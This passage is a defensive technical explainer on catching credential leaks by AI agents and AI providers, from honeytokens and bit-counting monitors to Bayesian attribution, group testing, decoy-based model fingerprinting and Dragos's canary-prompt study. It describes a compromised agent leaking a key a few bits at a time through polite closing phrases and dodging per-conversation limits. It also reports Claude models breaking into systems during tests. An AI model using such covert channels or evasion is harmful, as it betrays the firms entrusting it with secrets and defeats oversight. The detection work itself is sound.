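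A firm can run a probe only on a model it hosts itself, or with the help of the company that hosts the model. If a probe stops a request before the model answers, there is no leaked text to check the alarm against.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Any detector that produces a score needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. When El Yagoubi and colleagues set a low threshold for their language-model judge, it missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of harmless passages. With a high threshold, it missed 21.3% of leaks and flagged 1.2% of harmless passages.

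Chauhan and Revankar set the threshold of their honeytoken detector by *conformal calibration*, which fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. Suppose a firm will accept false alarms on 1% of honest outputs:

1. It collects 999 outputs that it knows to be honest and runs the detector on them.
2. It sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest.
3. It takes the 990th score as the threshold, so nine honest outputs score higher.
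4. From then on, it raises an alarm on any output that scores above the threshold.

The next honest output brings the number of scores to 1,000. If it comes from the same kind of work as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

For *n* honest outputs and an accepted false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). This rule needs at least 99 honest outputs for a rate of 1%, and at least 9,999 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

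The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but it covers only false alarms. A useless detector can meet the 1% limit and miss every leak. The 1% is also an average, so if most of the 999 outputs came from sales agents, the legal department's agents might set off false alarms far more often. The guarantee no longer holds when the work changes, because new outputs don't resemble the old ones.

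In a small test with a target of 99%, 98.4% of honest outputs fell below the threshold without calibration and 99.8% with it. The detector found every leaked honeytoken in that test, and Chauhan and Revankar put its detection rate for a single leaked token at 99%.

They generated the honeytokens from statistics on which characters follow which in real credentials, with some noise added so that the generator reveals little about any one of them. If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of an alarm is

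*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake. With one real key, four fakes and *β* at 1%, this comes to 79%. If the context also shows which key opens the database, the attacker can simply take that one, and the fakes are worthless.

### Leaking a few bits at a time

An agent can also leak a credential so slowly that no single message looks suspicious. Suppose instance 417 ends each email to a customer with one of eight polite phrases, chosen according to a code it shares with an outsider. Each choice carries three bits, so an alarm set to go off at four bits per message never goes off. The secret part of an AWS access key has 40 characters, each from a set of 64, which makes 240 bits. The outsider therefore has all of it after 80 emails, none of which contains any part of the key in readable form.

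Sending less information per message slows a leak but doesn't prevent it. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested several kinds of attack on seven models and found that the number of queries an attacker needed was roughly inversely proportional to the number of bits each query leaked. At one bit per email, instance 417 would need 240 emails.

Chauhan and Revankar's third monitor adds up the leakage over a conversation. After each reply, a trained program compares the real secret with 16 alternatives and estimates the probability *p* that the reply fits the real one best. The monitor then adds log₂(17*p*) bits to the total. This is zero when the reply reveals nothing and *p* is 1 in 17, and it reaches its maximum of 4.09 bits when the reply gives the secret away completely and *p* is 1. The system blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits, which takes at least three replies, so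 it relies on the other monitors to catch a credential that leaks in a single reply.

The monitor's estimate for instance 417 would pass 10 bits at the fourth email if it recognised all three bits in each email. But the monitor recognises only the kinds of leakage it has learned, and it might miss bits hidden in a choice of polite phrases. Chauhan and Revankar say that the estimate can be lower than the true leakage.

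They tested it on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight turns in which the agent leaked a little:

| Method | Conversations detected |
|---|---|
| Search for the exact credential | 0% |
| Honeytokens | 6% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on each turn | 12% |
| Running total with a 10-bit limit | 90% |

The running total caught 45 of the 50 conversations, on average at the ninth turn. With so few conversations, the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. In the five it missed, the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit. It made no false blocks, but every conversation contained an attack, so the test gives little evidence of how often an honest conversation would reach 10 bits.

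A different approach calculates an upper limit on how much could have leaked. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts how many tokens the model could have written at each position without failing a check, takes the base-2 logarithm of each count and adds up the results. Eight acceptable closing phrases would count as three bits whether or not the instance used them as a code. That makes the limit reliable, but an honest instance has the same eight phrases to choose from, so the limit can't show which instance is leaking.

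Chauhan and Revankar's running total restarts with each new conversation, so instance 417 could send nine bits, start a new conversation and send nine more. The firm should therefore keep a total for each secret across all the conversations in which it appears.

Keeping totals for longer can make legitimate work harder. *PlanTwin* (2026) tested a system that limits how much a cloud-based model may learn about each item in a firm's data. When the limits carried over across 58 tasks, the overall planning score fell only slightly, from 0.773 to 0.767. But on coding tasks, which kept returning to the same items, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

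Small errors add up too. Suppose honest messages score 0.1 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 messages the total averages 10 bits, so about half of all honest instances would have reached a fixed 10-bit limit. The limit should therefore rise with the number of messages. After *n* messages, the total has an expected value of 0.1*n* bits and, if the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.5√*n* bits. A limit four standard deviations above the expected total would be 30 bits after 100 messages.

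An instance that leaks an extra 0.1 bits per message would reach only about 20 bits by then. But its excess grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √*n*, so it would cross the limit at around message 400, having leaked about 40 of the key's 240 bits.

### The combined test and its blind spot

Chauhan and Revankar also tested the monitors together on attacks that take a single turn. They used prompts from public collections that the probe hadn't trained on, and 1,000 honest prompts to measure false alarms:

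| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on output | 55% | 8% |
| Search for honeytokens in output | 30% | 0% |
| Honeytoken search and incoming filter | 82% | 15% |
| Their system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Their probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Their full system | 94% | 1.8% |

The probe did worse here than in its own test, where its scores imply that it caught at least 98% of attacks. The 71% for the system without the probe is also hard to explain, because a search for honeytokens found only 30% and the running total can't reach its limit in one turn.

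At a false alarm rate of 1.8%, the full system would raise 1,800 false alarms in 100,000 honest requests. The honeytoken search found far fewer attacks but raised no false alarms, so its alarms are much better evidence against a particular instance.

Most seriously, the study left out credentials in structured tool arguments, such as the password field of a database call. Agents mostly use credentials this way, and Chauhan and Revankar call the omission "a severe structural blind spot". They recommend applying the honeytoken search and the running total to each tool call before it runs. AgentShield's fake credentials already work like this.

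### Fifty-three stolen credentials

The last chance to catch a stolen fake credential is when the thief tries to use it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offered visitors configuration files with fake AWS credentials. Over six days, six machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 of them, or 52 by the count in the body of the post.

On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later it made 19 requests to Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models, all for the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova range. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took one credential and tried the same model ten seconds later. AWS refused all these requests because the account behind the credentials had no permission to do anything. The post gives exact times only for these two thefts, so the ten-second delay may not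 apply to all 53.

The alarms showed which credentials the thief had tried, when, from which address, with what software and for what purpose. With a registry, an investigator could trace a credential to the file or instance that had held it.

They revealed much less about the thief. Anyone can rent a Google machine, and hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether the six belonged to one person or to several people sharing a program. The visitors had falsely identified themselves as well-known web crawlers, such as xAI's GrokBot. The Brussels machine didn't appear in the decoy servers' logs. The motive was also unclear, since the thief might have wanted to resell the keys, use the models or find out what else the keys could open.

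The address in an alarm may not be the thief's. In CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), six planted AWS keys were used within about 30 to 105 seconds after they were stolen. Some of the machines that tried them had never contacted the server that held them, so somebody must have passed the keys on. Attempts continued for at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts shut the server down. An investigator who blocked only the address in the first alarm would have missed most of this activity.

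Alarms for AWS keys are usually delayed until the activity appears in CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, although hrbrmstr says the alarm arrives before the attacker has finished. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes but doesn't guarantee it. *How fast is CloudTrail today* (Cox, 2023) measured an average of about two and a half minutes in one company's accounts, with 99% of entries arriving within just over five minutes and the slowest after more than 16 hours. The delay does no harm if the thief has only a fake key that opens nothing, but a thief who also took real keys from the same file can use them before the alarm arrives.

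Some uses of a decoy AWS key never raise an alarm because CloudTrail doesn't record every request, as Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* warns. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a partial remedy, which compares the CloudTrail log with a separate AWS record of when each key was last used and raises an alarm if that record shows a use later than any in the log.

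The thief's software may also recognise the decoy. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how an attacker stole the company's repository secrets and ran TruffleHog, a program that checks whether keys work. When TruffleHog checked the AWS keys Grafana had planted as decoys, it triggered an alarm. But TruffleHog can identify the free version of these decoy keys without contacting AWS, so Grafana would have received no alarm if it had used those.

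## From an alarm to a named suspect

An alarm shows that somebody touched a decoy or that marked text has left the firm. Before naming instance 417 as the source, an investigator needs to know how likely the alarm would be if 417 were compromised and how likely it would be if 417 were honest.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the firm's 1,000 instances each run for several weeks, and exactly one is compromised. Each day, an honest instance touches a decoy with probability 0.001 and the compromised one with probability 0.5. Today, instance 417 touches a decoy.

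The alarm means there is about a one-in-three chance that 417 is compromised. The chance is not 99.9%, even though an honest instance triggers an alarm only one day in 1,000, because the 999 honest instances together produce about one alarm a day. The compromised instance produces one every two days, so only about a third of the alarms come from it.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Let *C* mean that 417 is compromised, *H* that it is honest and *A* that it set off an alarm. *P*(*C* | *A*) is the probability that 417 is compromised, given the alarm:

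*P*(*C* | *A*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*A* | *C*) / [*P*(*C*) × *P*(*A* | *C*) + *P*(*H*) × *P*(*A* | *H*)]

= (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.33

Ignoring how few of the suspects are guilty is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because of it, the false-alarm rate is what limits the performance of systems that detect intruders. The same is true here. If the compromised instance touched a decoy on 93% of days instead of 50%, the probability that an instance touching a decoy is the compromised one would rise only from 33% to 48%. If honest instances instead touched decoys a tenth as often, it would rise to 83%. Moving a decoy that honest instances often touch therefore helps more than making the decoys more tempting.

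Scanners of outgoing text have the same problem. Take a honeytoken detector like Chauhan and Revankar's that flags 1% of honest outputs and misses 1% of leaked tokens. If 1,000 instances each produce one output and one of them leaks a token, the detector will raise about ten false alarms along with the true one, so each flagged instance has a 9% chance of being the source.

These calculations also assume that the firm knows one instance is compromised. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, then after a single decoy alarm there is about a 5% chance that instance 417 is compromised.

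### When a second alarm helps

Suppose 417 also sets off an alarm the next day. The compromised instance sets off alarms on both days with probability 0.25. If honest mistakes are independent, a given honest instance does so with probability one in a million, so the chance that any of the 999 honest instances does is about one in 1,000. The odds that 417 is compromised are therefore 250 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

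Days without an alarm are also evidence. Over 30 days, there is about a 35% chance that at least one honest instance will set off alarms on two different days. An instance compromised for the whole month would have set off about 15, so two alarms in 30 days point to an honest instance, unless the compromise began recently.

The 99.6% also depends on honest mistakes being independent. If whatever caused an honest instance's first alarm is still there the next day, a second alarm means much less:

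| Chance that an honest instance's alarm recurs the next day | Probability that 417 is compromised after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent mistakes) | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |

The case in the last row can easily happen. Suppose all the false alarms come from two honest instances whose setup script reads a whole folder, decoy included, on half of all days. Together they average one alarm a day, so the firm's false-alarm rate is the same as before. But each of them is as likely to repeat its alarm as the compromised instance is, so a second alarm doesn't help distinguish them from it.

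Different instances can also make the same mistake for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Mistakes were more alike among more accurate models. Exam questions are very different from decoys, but instances of a single model should have even more in common than different models do. If ten instances touch the same decoy in one morning, the investigator should first look for something they all read, such as a new wiki page with a wrong file path.

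After a single alarm, the firm may do best to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In the example, the compromised instance takes two days on average to set off another alarm. While it waits, the firm can limit 417 to files that would do little harm if leaked.

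### How an honest instance's mark gets out

Long random marks almost never match by coincidence, so if instance 417's mark turns up on a forum, the text came from 417's version. The uncertainty is about who passed it on. If there is a 5% chance that another instance obtained that version from a shared folder, a longer mark won't reduce that chance.

| Innocent route | What happens | What to check |
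|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 417 saves a note containing its marked sentence, and instance 88 reads the note and leaks it | Who read the note |
| Cache | The file system gives 88 a stored copy of 417's version | The text that 88 actually received |
| Backup | A thief steals a backup containing every version | Whether versions that no instance read have leaked too |
| Scanner | A security program opens a marked web address it found in stored text | The times and addresses of the firm's own scans |
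| Quotation | 417 quotes the sentence in a legitimate report, and a reader leaks the report | Whether 417's earlier work contains the mark |
| Issuing system | Someone who can see all the versions leaks 417's | Who had access to that system |

*AuditShare (2019)*, a proposal for tracing leaks of shared data, criticises earlier methods for overlooking the last of these. A sender knows what each recipient received, so it can leak a recipient's version by accident or use it to frame them. Few systems keep a record of sharing that nobody can alter, so either side can deny what was shared. An organisation can reduce this risk by making registry entries impossible to edit after it issues the marks.

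The firm's own software also sets off decoys. Tracebit, which sells decoys, recommends steering approved agents away from them to limit these accidental alarms. That should reduce false accusations, as long as the agents' instructions don't name the decoys.

Separate decoys can help show which route an intruder took. In an analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, Tracebit notes that the AI agents first exploited a flaw that let them read files and later one that let them run code. Fake credentials unique to each container, an isolated part of the system, would have shown which flaw the agents were using.

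### Halving the suspects

If several suspects remain, the firm can issue new marks to narrow them down. The mathematics comes from group testing, which Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (*Group Testing*, 2019) trace to the United States in the 1940s, when the army was screening recruits for syphilis. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them at once.

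To find one leaker among 1,024 suspects, the firm can proceed as follows:

1. It divides the suspects into two groups of 512.
2. It gives one group version A of a new document and the other group version B.
3. When version A leaks, it clears everyone who received version B, or the reverse.
4. It divides the remaining group in half and repeats the test with another document.

The number of suspects falls to 512, 256, 128 and so on, and one is left after ten rounds. This assumes that there is only one source, that it leaks every time and that no version gets out by an innocent route.

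No other method that gets one of two possible results each round can do better. After *T* rounds there are 2ᵀ possible sequences of results, so the chance of naming the right suspect among 1,024 is at most 2ᵀ / 1,024, which is one half after nine rounds.

More versions make the search faster. Two rounds are enough with 32 versions per round, and a single round is enough with 1,024. Two versions are still useful when a leak is likely to reveal only one fact, such as whether a price will rise or fall.

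An instance that exists for only four minutes will be gone before ten rounds are finished, so halving works better on suspects that last, such as tools, model hosts and the standard set-ups from which the firm starts its instances. Finding one bad tool among 12 takes at most four rounds.

### Incomplete marks and occasional leaks

The firm can also combine all ten tests in one file by marking it with ten two-way wording choices, each of which replaces one round.

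If only seven of the ten choices appear in the leaked passage, eight suspects remain, and without other evidence, a guess among them has at most a one-in-eight chance of being right. The firm can then give each of the eight its own version of the next file.

*Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data (2020)* describes another way to calculate the probability of guilt, which weighs each leaked detail by the number of suspects who received it. If *n* suspects received a detail, each has a 1 − 1/*n* chance of not having leaked it. Multiplying these chances across a suspect's matching details gives the probability that the suspect leaked none of them, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of guilt. In this example, 512 suspects had each of the seven choices, so a suspect who matches all seven would have only a 1.4% probability of guilt. The figure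 is low because the method treats each detail as a separate leak, perhaps from a different source. For a continuous passage from one copy, the 12.5% from the previous paragraph is right. If several suspects have pooled their versions, the source may not be among the eight.

A source that leaks only sometimes takes longer to find. Suppose it leaks in half the rounds. If both groups have received a version, a round without a leak gives no information, and the firm repeats the round. The firm needs 20 rounds on average to get ten results, and 28 rounds to have a 95% chance of getting them.

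Giving the document to only one group is a mistake, because if nothing leaks, the source might be in the other group or might have received the document and not leaked it. One round without a leak lowers the chance that the source is in the group that received the document from 50% to only 33%, and it takes five such rounds to lower it to 3%. Giving the document to one group yields at most 0.32 bits of information per round, compared with 0.5 when both groups have a version, so even the best design of this kind would need about 31 rounds.

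Missed leaks and false alarms also call for different reasoning. Scarlett and Johnson (2018), in *Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, found that group testing can perform quite differently under the two kinds of error, even when both reduce the information a test can carry by the same amount. If a source often doesn't leak the version it receives, but versions never get out by accident, one leaked version is conclusive and the absence of a leak proves little. If versions often get out innocently, a leaked version is weaker evidence.

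### Rounds in sequence or all at once

In *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, Aldridge (2012) proved that the same lower limit on the number of tests applies whether the investigator chooses them one at a time, using earlier results, or all in advance. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) showed that when tests sometimes miss a source, three batches are enough to reach the theoretical limit in very large groups.

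Planning ahead takes more tests when there are several sources and the firm insists on certainty. Aldridge and colleagues explain that the number of tests then grows at least with the square of the number of sources, until testing everyone individually would be just as easy. When tests are done in sequence, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of sources.

If a firm has only one leaker, issuing all the marks at once may identify the agent from a single leak, before the agent has time to notice a pattern. Issuing them in separate rounds requires the agent to leak repeatedly, but it lets the firm adapt. For example, if the leaked text keeps the figures but changes the wording, the firm can mark the next document through its choice of facts. A sensible compromise is to put ten or more marks in the first file and issue new ones only to the remaining suspects.

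### Recognising the model behind an attack

An agent's behaviour also holds clues to what it is. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) describes decoy services that identify the model behind an attack and its *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs its commands.

One decoy is an MCP server that offers access keys. An agent has to name its model to open a session, and write several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, to get the keys. The system accepts the first plausible name, ignoring the placeholders and names of retired models that agents often give instead of their own. If it finds none, it compares sequences of two to five characters in the agent's writing with those in samples from known models.

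Another decoy identifies the harness. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the agent's software times out. It also shows the agent three fake credentials. Some harnesses hide part of a credential from the model, so the version the agent later submits reveals which harness it came through.

| What the system identified | Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 15 | Stated name and writing | 90–92% |
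| Model, out of 15 | Stated name only | 84–90% |
| Model, out of 15 | Writing only | 45% on one decoy, 54% on another |
| Model, on a kind of task not in the samples | Writing only | 36% and 54% |
| Harness, out of four | Behaviour of the software | 92% |

Most of the accuracy in identifying models therefore comes from agents stating their own names. Identification from the writing alone is much less accurate, although a random guess would be right only 7% of the time. In the harness test, only one model, Claude Opus 5, ran in the Claude Code harness, so the effects of the model and the harness are hard to separate.

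Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identification from writing fell only from 81% to 77%. This was an easier test for the writing method than the main one, because it used a single task and the system already had samples covering every model, harness and task.

None of this can separate instance 417 from instance 418 if both run the same model in the same harness. The method relies on lasting differences between models, and copies of one model have none, although their wording varies at random from run to run. Their contexts do differ, so if a visitor to a decoy mentions a customer that only 417 deals with, that is good evidence against 417, but the customer's name is then serving as a mark.

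*Detecting Shadow AI (2026)*, a study of unapproved agents on company computers, also finds that behaviour alone is not enough. Its detector combines behaviour with evidence of identity, such as which model service a program contacts.

Knowing the model can still narrow the search. Suppose the firm runs three models and 100 of its 1,000 instances use the rarest. The system identifies each model correctly 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the other two. If it picks the rarest model, the chance that the source is among those 100 instances rises from 10% to 67%. If the harness is one the firm doesn't use, the visitor is probably an outsider, perhaps with a stolen credential.

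### Confirming the suspect

A confirmation test has to separate 417 from everything else that handled its version. The firm prepares a new file with fresh marks and issues it in three ways:

- 417 receives one version.
- Nine similar instances, with the same model, tools and kind of work, each receive their own version. They are the control group.
- One version goes into storage, and no instance receives it.

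The marks have to be new because an old one may already be in a cache, a backup or another instance's notes. For the same reason, none of the ten should be able to save the file to shared memory during the test.

If the stored version leaks, the fault lies in the storage or the issuing system. If several of the control versions leak, the instances probably share a cause. If only 417's version leaks, the case against 417 is stronger but not complete. If all ten versions were equally likely to leak, 417's would surface first one time in ten. The chance of that happening twice, the second time with a new set of marks, would be one in 100.

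The next step is to find out why 417 leaks. The investigator gives a clean instance the same context, with fake secrets in place of the real ones and no access to the outside world, and runs it several times. If it leaks in some of these reruns, the investigator can change one thing at a time:

| Change | If the leak stops | If the leak continues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect document | The document was at least part of the cause | Suspect another document, a tool or the model |
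| Replace a tool with a harmless substitute | The tool, or something it returned, was involved | Suspect the context or the model |
| Use a different model | The original model was more susceptible | Suspect a document or tool that affects both models |

A leak can have more than one cause. A hostile web page may cause a leak only in a model that follows its instructions, and the firm should then deal with both the page and the model.

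A rerun without outside access won't expose a tool that leaks by itself, as postmark-mcp did, so the firm also has to send its marked test message through each tool.

Each version of the rerun needs enough repetitions to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose 20 reruns with the web page produce five leaks, and 20 without it produce none. If the page made no difference, all five leaks would occur in the reruns with the page only about 2.4% of the time.

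If 417 had read 64 documents, the investigator can search them by halves. One set of reruns includes the first 32 documents and another includes the remaining 32. The cause is in whichever half produces a leak, and the investigator then splits that half again. Six such steps find a single bad document. If neither half produces a leak after many reruns, the attack may need two documents together.

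Another AI model can help read the transcripts, but its assessment isn't fully independent. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Such a judge might miss 417's mistake for the same reason.

### Responding once the source is known

The response should begin before the investigation is complete, since a compromised instance can keep leaking while the firm runs its tests. The order matters, because shutting the instance down first can destroy the evidence:

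1. Save 417's context, transcript and memory, and note the exact versions of its tools.
2. Cut off its network access and pause it without deleting it.
3. Revoke every real credential that it held or read, and any that it passed to subagents.
4. Replace the marks and decoys that the leak exposed.
5. Find every other instance that shared the cause, and check those too.

The last step may matter most. Suppose the cause was a web page, and the logs show that 38 other instances read it. If the page makes one reader in ten leak, the chance that none of the 38 leaked is only about 2%, even if none has set off an alarm. If the cause was a tool, the list includes every instance that used the same version, and if the cause was the model, the list includes every instance running it.

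Investigators can spread a hostile prompt themselves, as Anthropic's staff realised after discussing the credential-stealing prompt on Slack. Evoke Security's *PromptFix* quotes Anthropic as saying, "The payload was now ambient." A firm should keep hostile text where its agents can't reach it, and describe it in reports without copying it.

When the source of a leak is an outside company, the firm can stop sending it data. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many AI providers, did this on 22 November 2026, three days after Dragos published its findings about stolen prompts. According to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), OpenRouter removed three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints, the connection points to models, as eligible for requests that must not be stored. OpenRouter said it had notified all customers who might have been affected.

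A fault in the model itself takes longer to fix. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic added pre-release checks for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the permitted limits. It also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. A firm that only uses the model can't make such changes, but it can switch to another model or restrict what its instances can reach. The firm should then repeat the reruns that leaked, and return the other instances to confidential work only if the leak does not recur.

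## A worked case: two million marked prompts sent to AI providers

Even if none of a firm's agents leaks anything, the pricing file can still get out, because each agent sends its prompts to at least one outside company that can read them. From July to November 2026, a team under HD Moore, chief research officer of Dragos, tested how well such companies guard what they receive by sending about two million marked prompts to widely used AI services and waiting for somebody to use the marks. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, further thefts of prompts, and companies that ignored requests not to store data.

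An *inference provider* runs models for paying customers. Many customers reach providers through a *router* such as OpenRouter, which chooses a provider for each request. The provider may run the model itself, or it may pass the request to a reseller or to the lab that made the model. Every company that handles the request can read the whole prompt and answer, so any of several companies could have leaked a prompt, including some the customer has never heard of.

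### What each prompt carried

Every prompt contained a web address and credentials that appeared nowhere else. The credentials included AWS keys, which worked but led to empty accounts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. A working key gives a thief a reason to carry on, unlike the keys in the thefts hrbrmstr described, which AWS refused. The thief can log in and look around while AWS records each step.

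Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). Long random marks almost never match by chance, so a used key can be traced to a single request.

Dragos needed many prompts because a thief might see only a small part of a provider's traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 leaks, Dragos would need to send about 3,000 prompts to that provider for a 95% chance that at least one leaks. The prompts also had to cover many combinations of provider, model, router and privacy setting. If two million prompts were spread evenly over 2,000 routes, each route would get 1,000, which gives a 63% chance of catching such a leak.

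### Finding out where a prompt goes

Before blaming a company on the route, an investigator has to know which companies are on it. Moore's team built what he called "something like traceroute for AI inference", after the standard tool that lists the machines an internet message passes through. KBY Technologies describes two techniques:

1. The request includes the address of an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetches the image reveals its own network address and the time.
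2. The request contains a small mistake. The system that notices it sends back an error message, and each router on the return path wraps that message in one of its own. The layers show the order of the companies.

Fetching the image is normal, since a model can't describe a picture it hasn't received. The fetch helps to map the route but isn't evidence of a leak. Use of the secret web address or the keys is evidence, because nothing in the request gives a company a reason to use them.

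Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Neither test can detect a company whose system fetches no images and passes on error messages unchanged.

### From a used key to a provider

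In the largest of the three breaches, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each key in exactly one request. Somebody then used them. The reasoning from there is short:

1. The AWS log shows which key the thief tried, when and from what address.
2. The registry shows that this key went out once, to one provider, at a known time.
3. Only Dragos, the companies on that route and anyone who took the key from them could have had it.
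4. If Dragos's own systems had leaked, keys meant for other providers would probably have turned up as well.

The attacker had stolen every request from those windows. All 200 keys sent were stolen, so the attacker was almost certainly copying at least 98.5% of the traffic. At a lower rate, the chance of getting all 200 would be under 5%. Dragos concluded that the attacker had almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, which is a safe conclusion here because an attacker who takes everything isn't singling out the bait.

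Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. A rejected request can therefore serve as a mark that shows how deep in those systems a leak occurred, because it rules out every system past the point of rejection. However, the provider might also have kept rejected requests in an error log, and an attacker who could read that log would have obtained the same keys. KBY Technologies rightly treats Dragos's explanation as an interpretation, not a confirmed cause.

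The thief tested some keys within hours, listed the accounts' storage, searched two AWS services that hold passwords and settings, and tried to add new users to keep access. AWS received tens of thousands of requests made with the keys. On 1 November the thief also began using ARTEX, an AI-driven program for testing security, but only to check that keys already stolen still worked. The names of ARTEX and Kali Linux, a version of Linux popular with hackers, appeared in the AWS log, but only in a small fraction of the traffic, so a firm that searched its logs for those names would miss most of the activity.

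Dragos also thinks that one attacker broke into two of the three providers, because a single rented server used secrets from both almost immediately. This links the two thefts but doesn't prove that there were two break-ins. If both providers passed requests through the same outside company, one break-in there would have exposed both sets of secrets. A criminal who collects stolen secrets from several thieves could also have used both sets, although the short delay makes this less likely.

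The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about it until Dragos told them. Three is a minimum, because the method can find only thieves who use what they steal. It would not have detected a competitor that only read the prompts for business plans.

### The reseller nobody had mentioned

Some people read the prompts without breaking into anything. One marketplace for model access sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers set low prices, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who opened the planted links and tried the passwords by hand.

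One of them, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in to try to log in to Dragos's test servers as the administrator. The same machine then tested several of the planted AWS keys. According to the registry, one of those keys had gone to a different router, which had no declared connection to the marketplace.

An investigator with only the registry would have suspected that router, or the provider it was supposed to use, of stealing the key. The French machine pointed to another explanation, since its owner was already reading prompts from the marketplace. The router had been forwarding some of its customers' prompts to the marketplace without their consent, but it hadn't tried the key. Its operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

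Identifying the seller is harder if the marketplace chooses one automatically. A firm could record the list of prices whenever it sends a marked prompt. If seller 12 was cheapest at 14:05 and seller 30 at 14:10, keys sent at those two times would point to different sellers, provided the marketplace really does choose the cheapest.

### Separating companies on the same route

A mark in the prompt can't distinguish between companies that all receive the same prompt. The sender can, however, vary the route. Suppose a firm uses router R, hosts A and B, and lab L, and sends 50 marked prompts along each of four routes:

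| Route | Companies that can read the prompt | Does anyone use the marks? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, A | No |
| 2 | R, A, L | Yes |
| 3 | B, L | Yes |
| 4 | B | No |

If there is one source, it is L, the only company on both leaking routes. The lack of leaks from routes 1 and 4 is also evidence that R, A and B are not the source, but its strength depends on how often the source leaks. If a company used the marks in half of all prompts, the chance of it using none of the 50 marked prompts would be less than one in a quadrillion. If it used them in only one prompt in 1,000, it would use none of the 50 about 95% of the time, so finding no leak would barely help to clear it.

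In Dragos's report, the results for one unnamed Chinese AI lab follow this pattern. The lab's system opened secret addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It also opened addresses from prompts sent to American hosts that resell those models, so the hosts were passing requests back to the lab. Later, a program on another company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, again only those in prompts for that lab's models.

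Timing can also help narrow down which company leaked the keys. If a router moves from host A to host B at noon, and thieves use only the keys sent before noon, the likely source is A. This comparison uses the time each prompt was sent, which the registry records, because a thief may wait weeks before trying a key. An investigator can also ask each company on the route what it was doing on the affected dates.

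None of this can distinguish between two companies that always appear together. If host A sends every request for L's models through an undisclosed company X, a leak on that route could come from X or L. To tell them apart, the firm needs a second route that reaches L without X. On the several hundred routes with an unidentified system, Dragos couldn't even be sure who the extra suspect was.

### What zero data retention promises

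*Zero data retention* (ZDR) means that a company does not routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing the request. Customers usually ask for it with a setting, and the router is then supposed to use only providers that offer it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the setting binds only the company that receives the request, although several others may handle it afterwards.

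In the two smaller breaches, the stolen prompts included some with the ZDR setting. The providers may still have kept their promise, because an attacker can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it. As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The same applies to the largest breach if Dragos is right that the thief copied prompts as they arrived.

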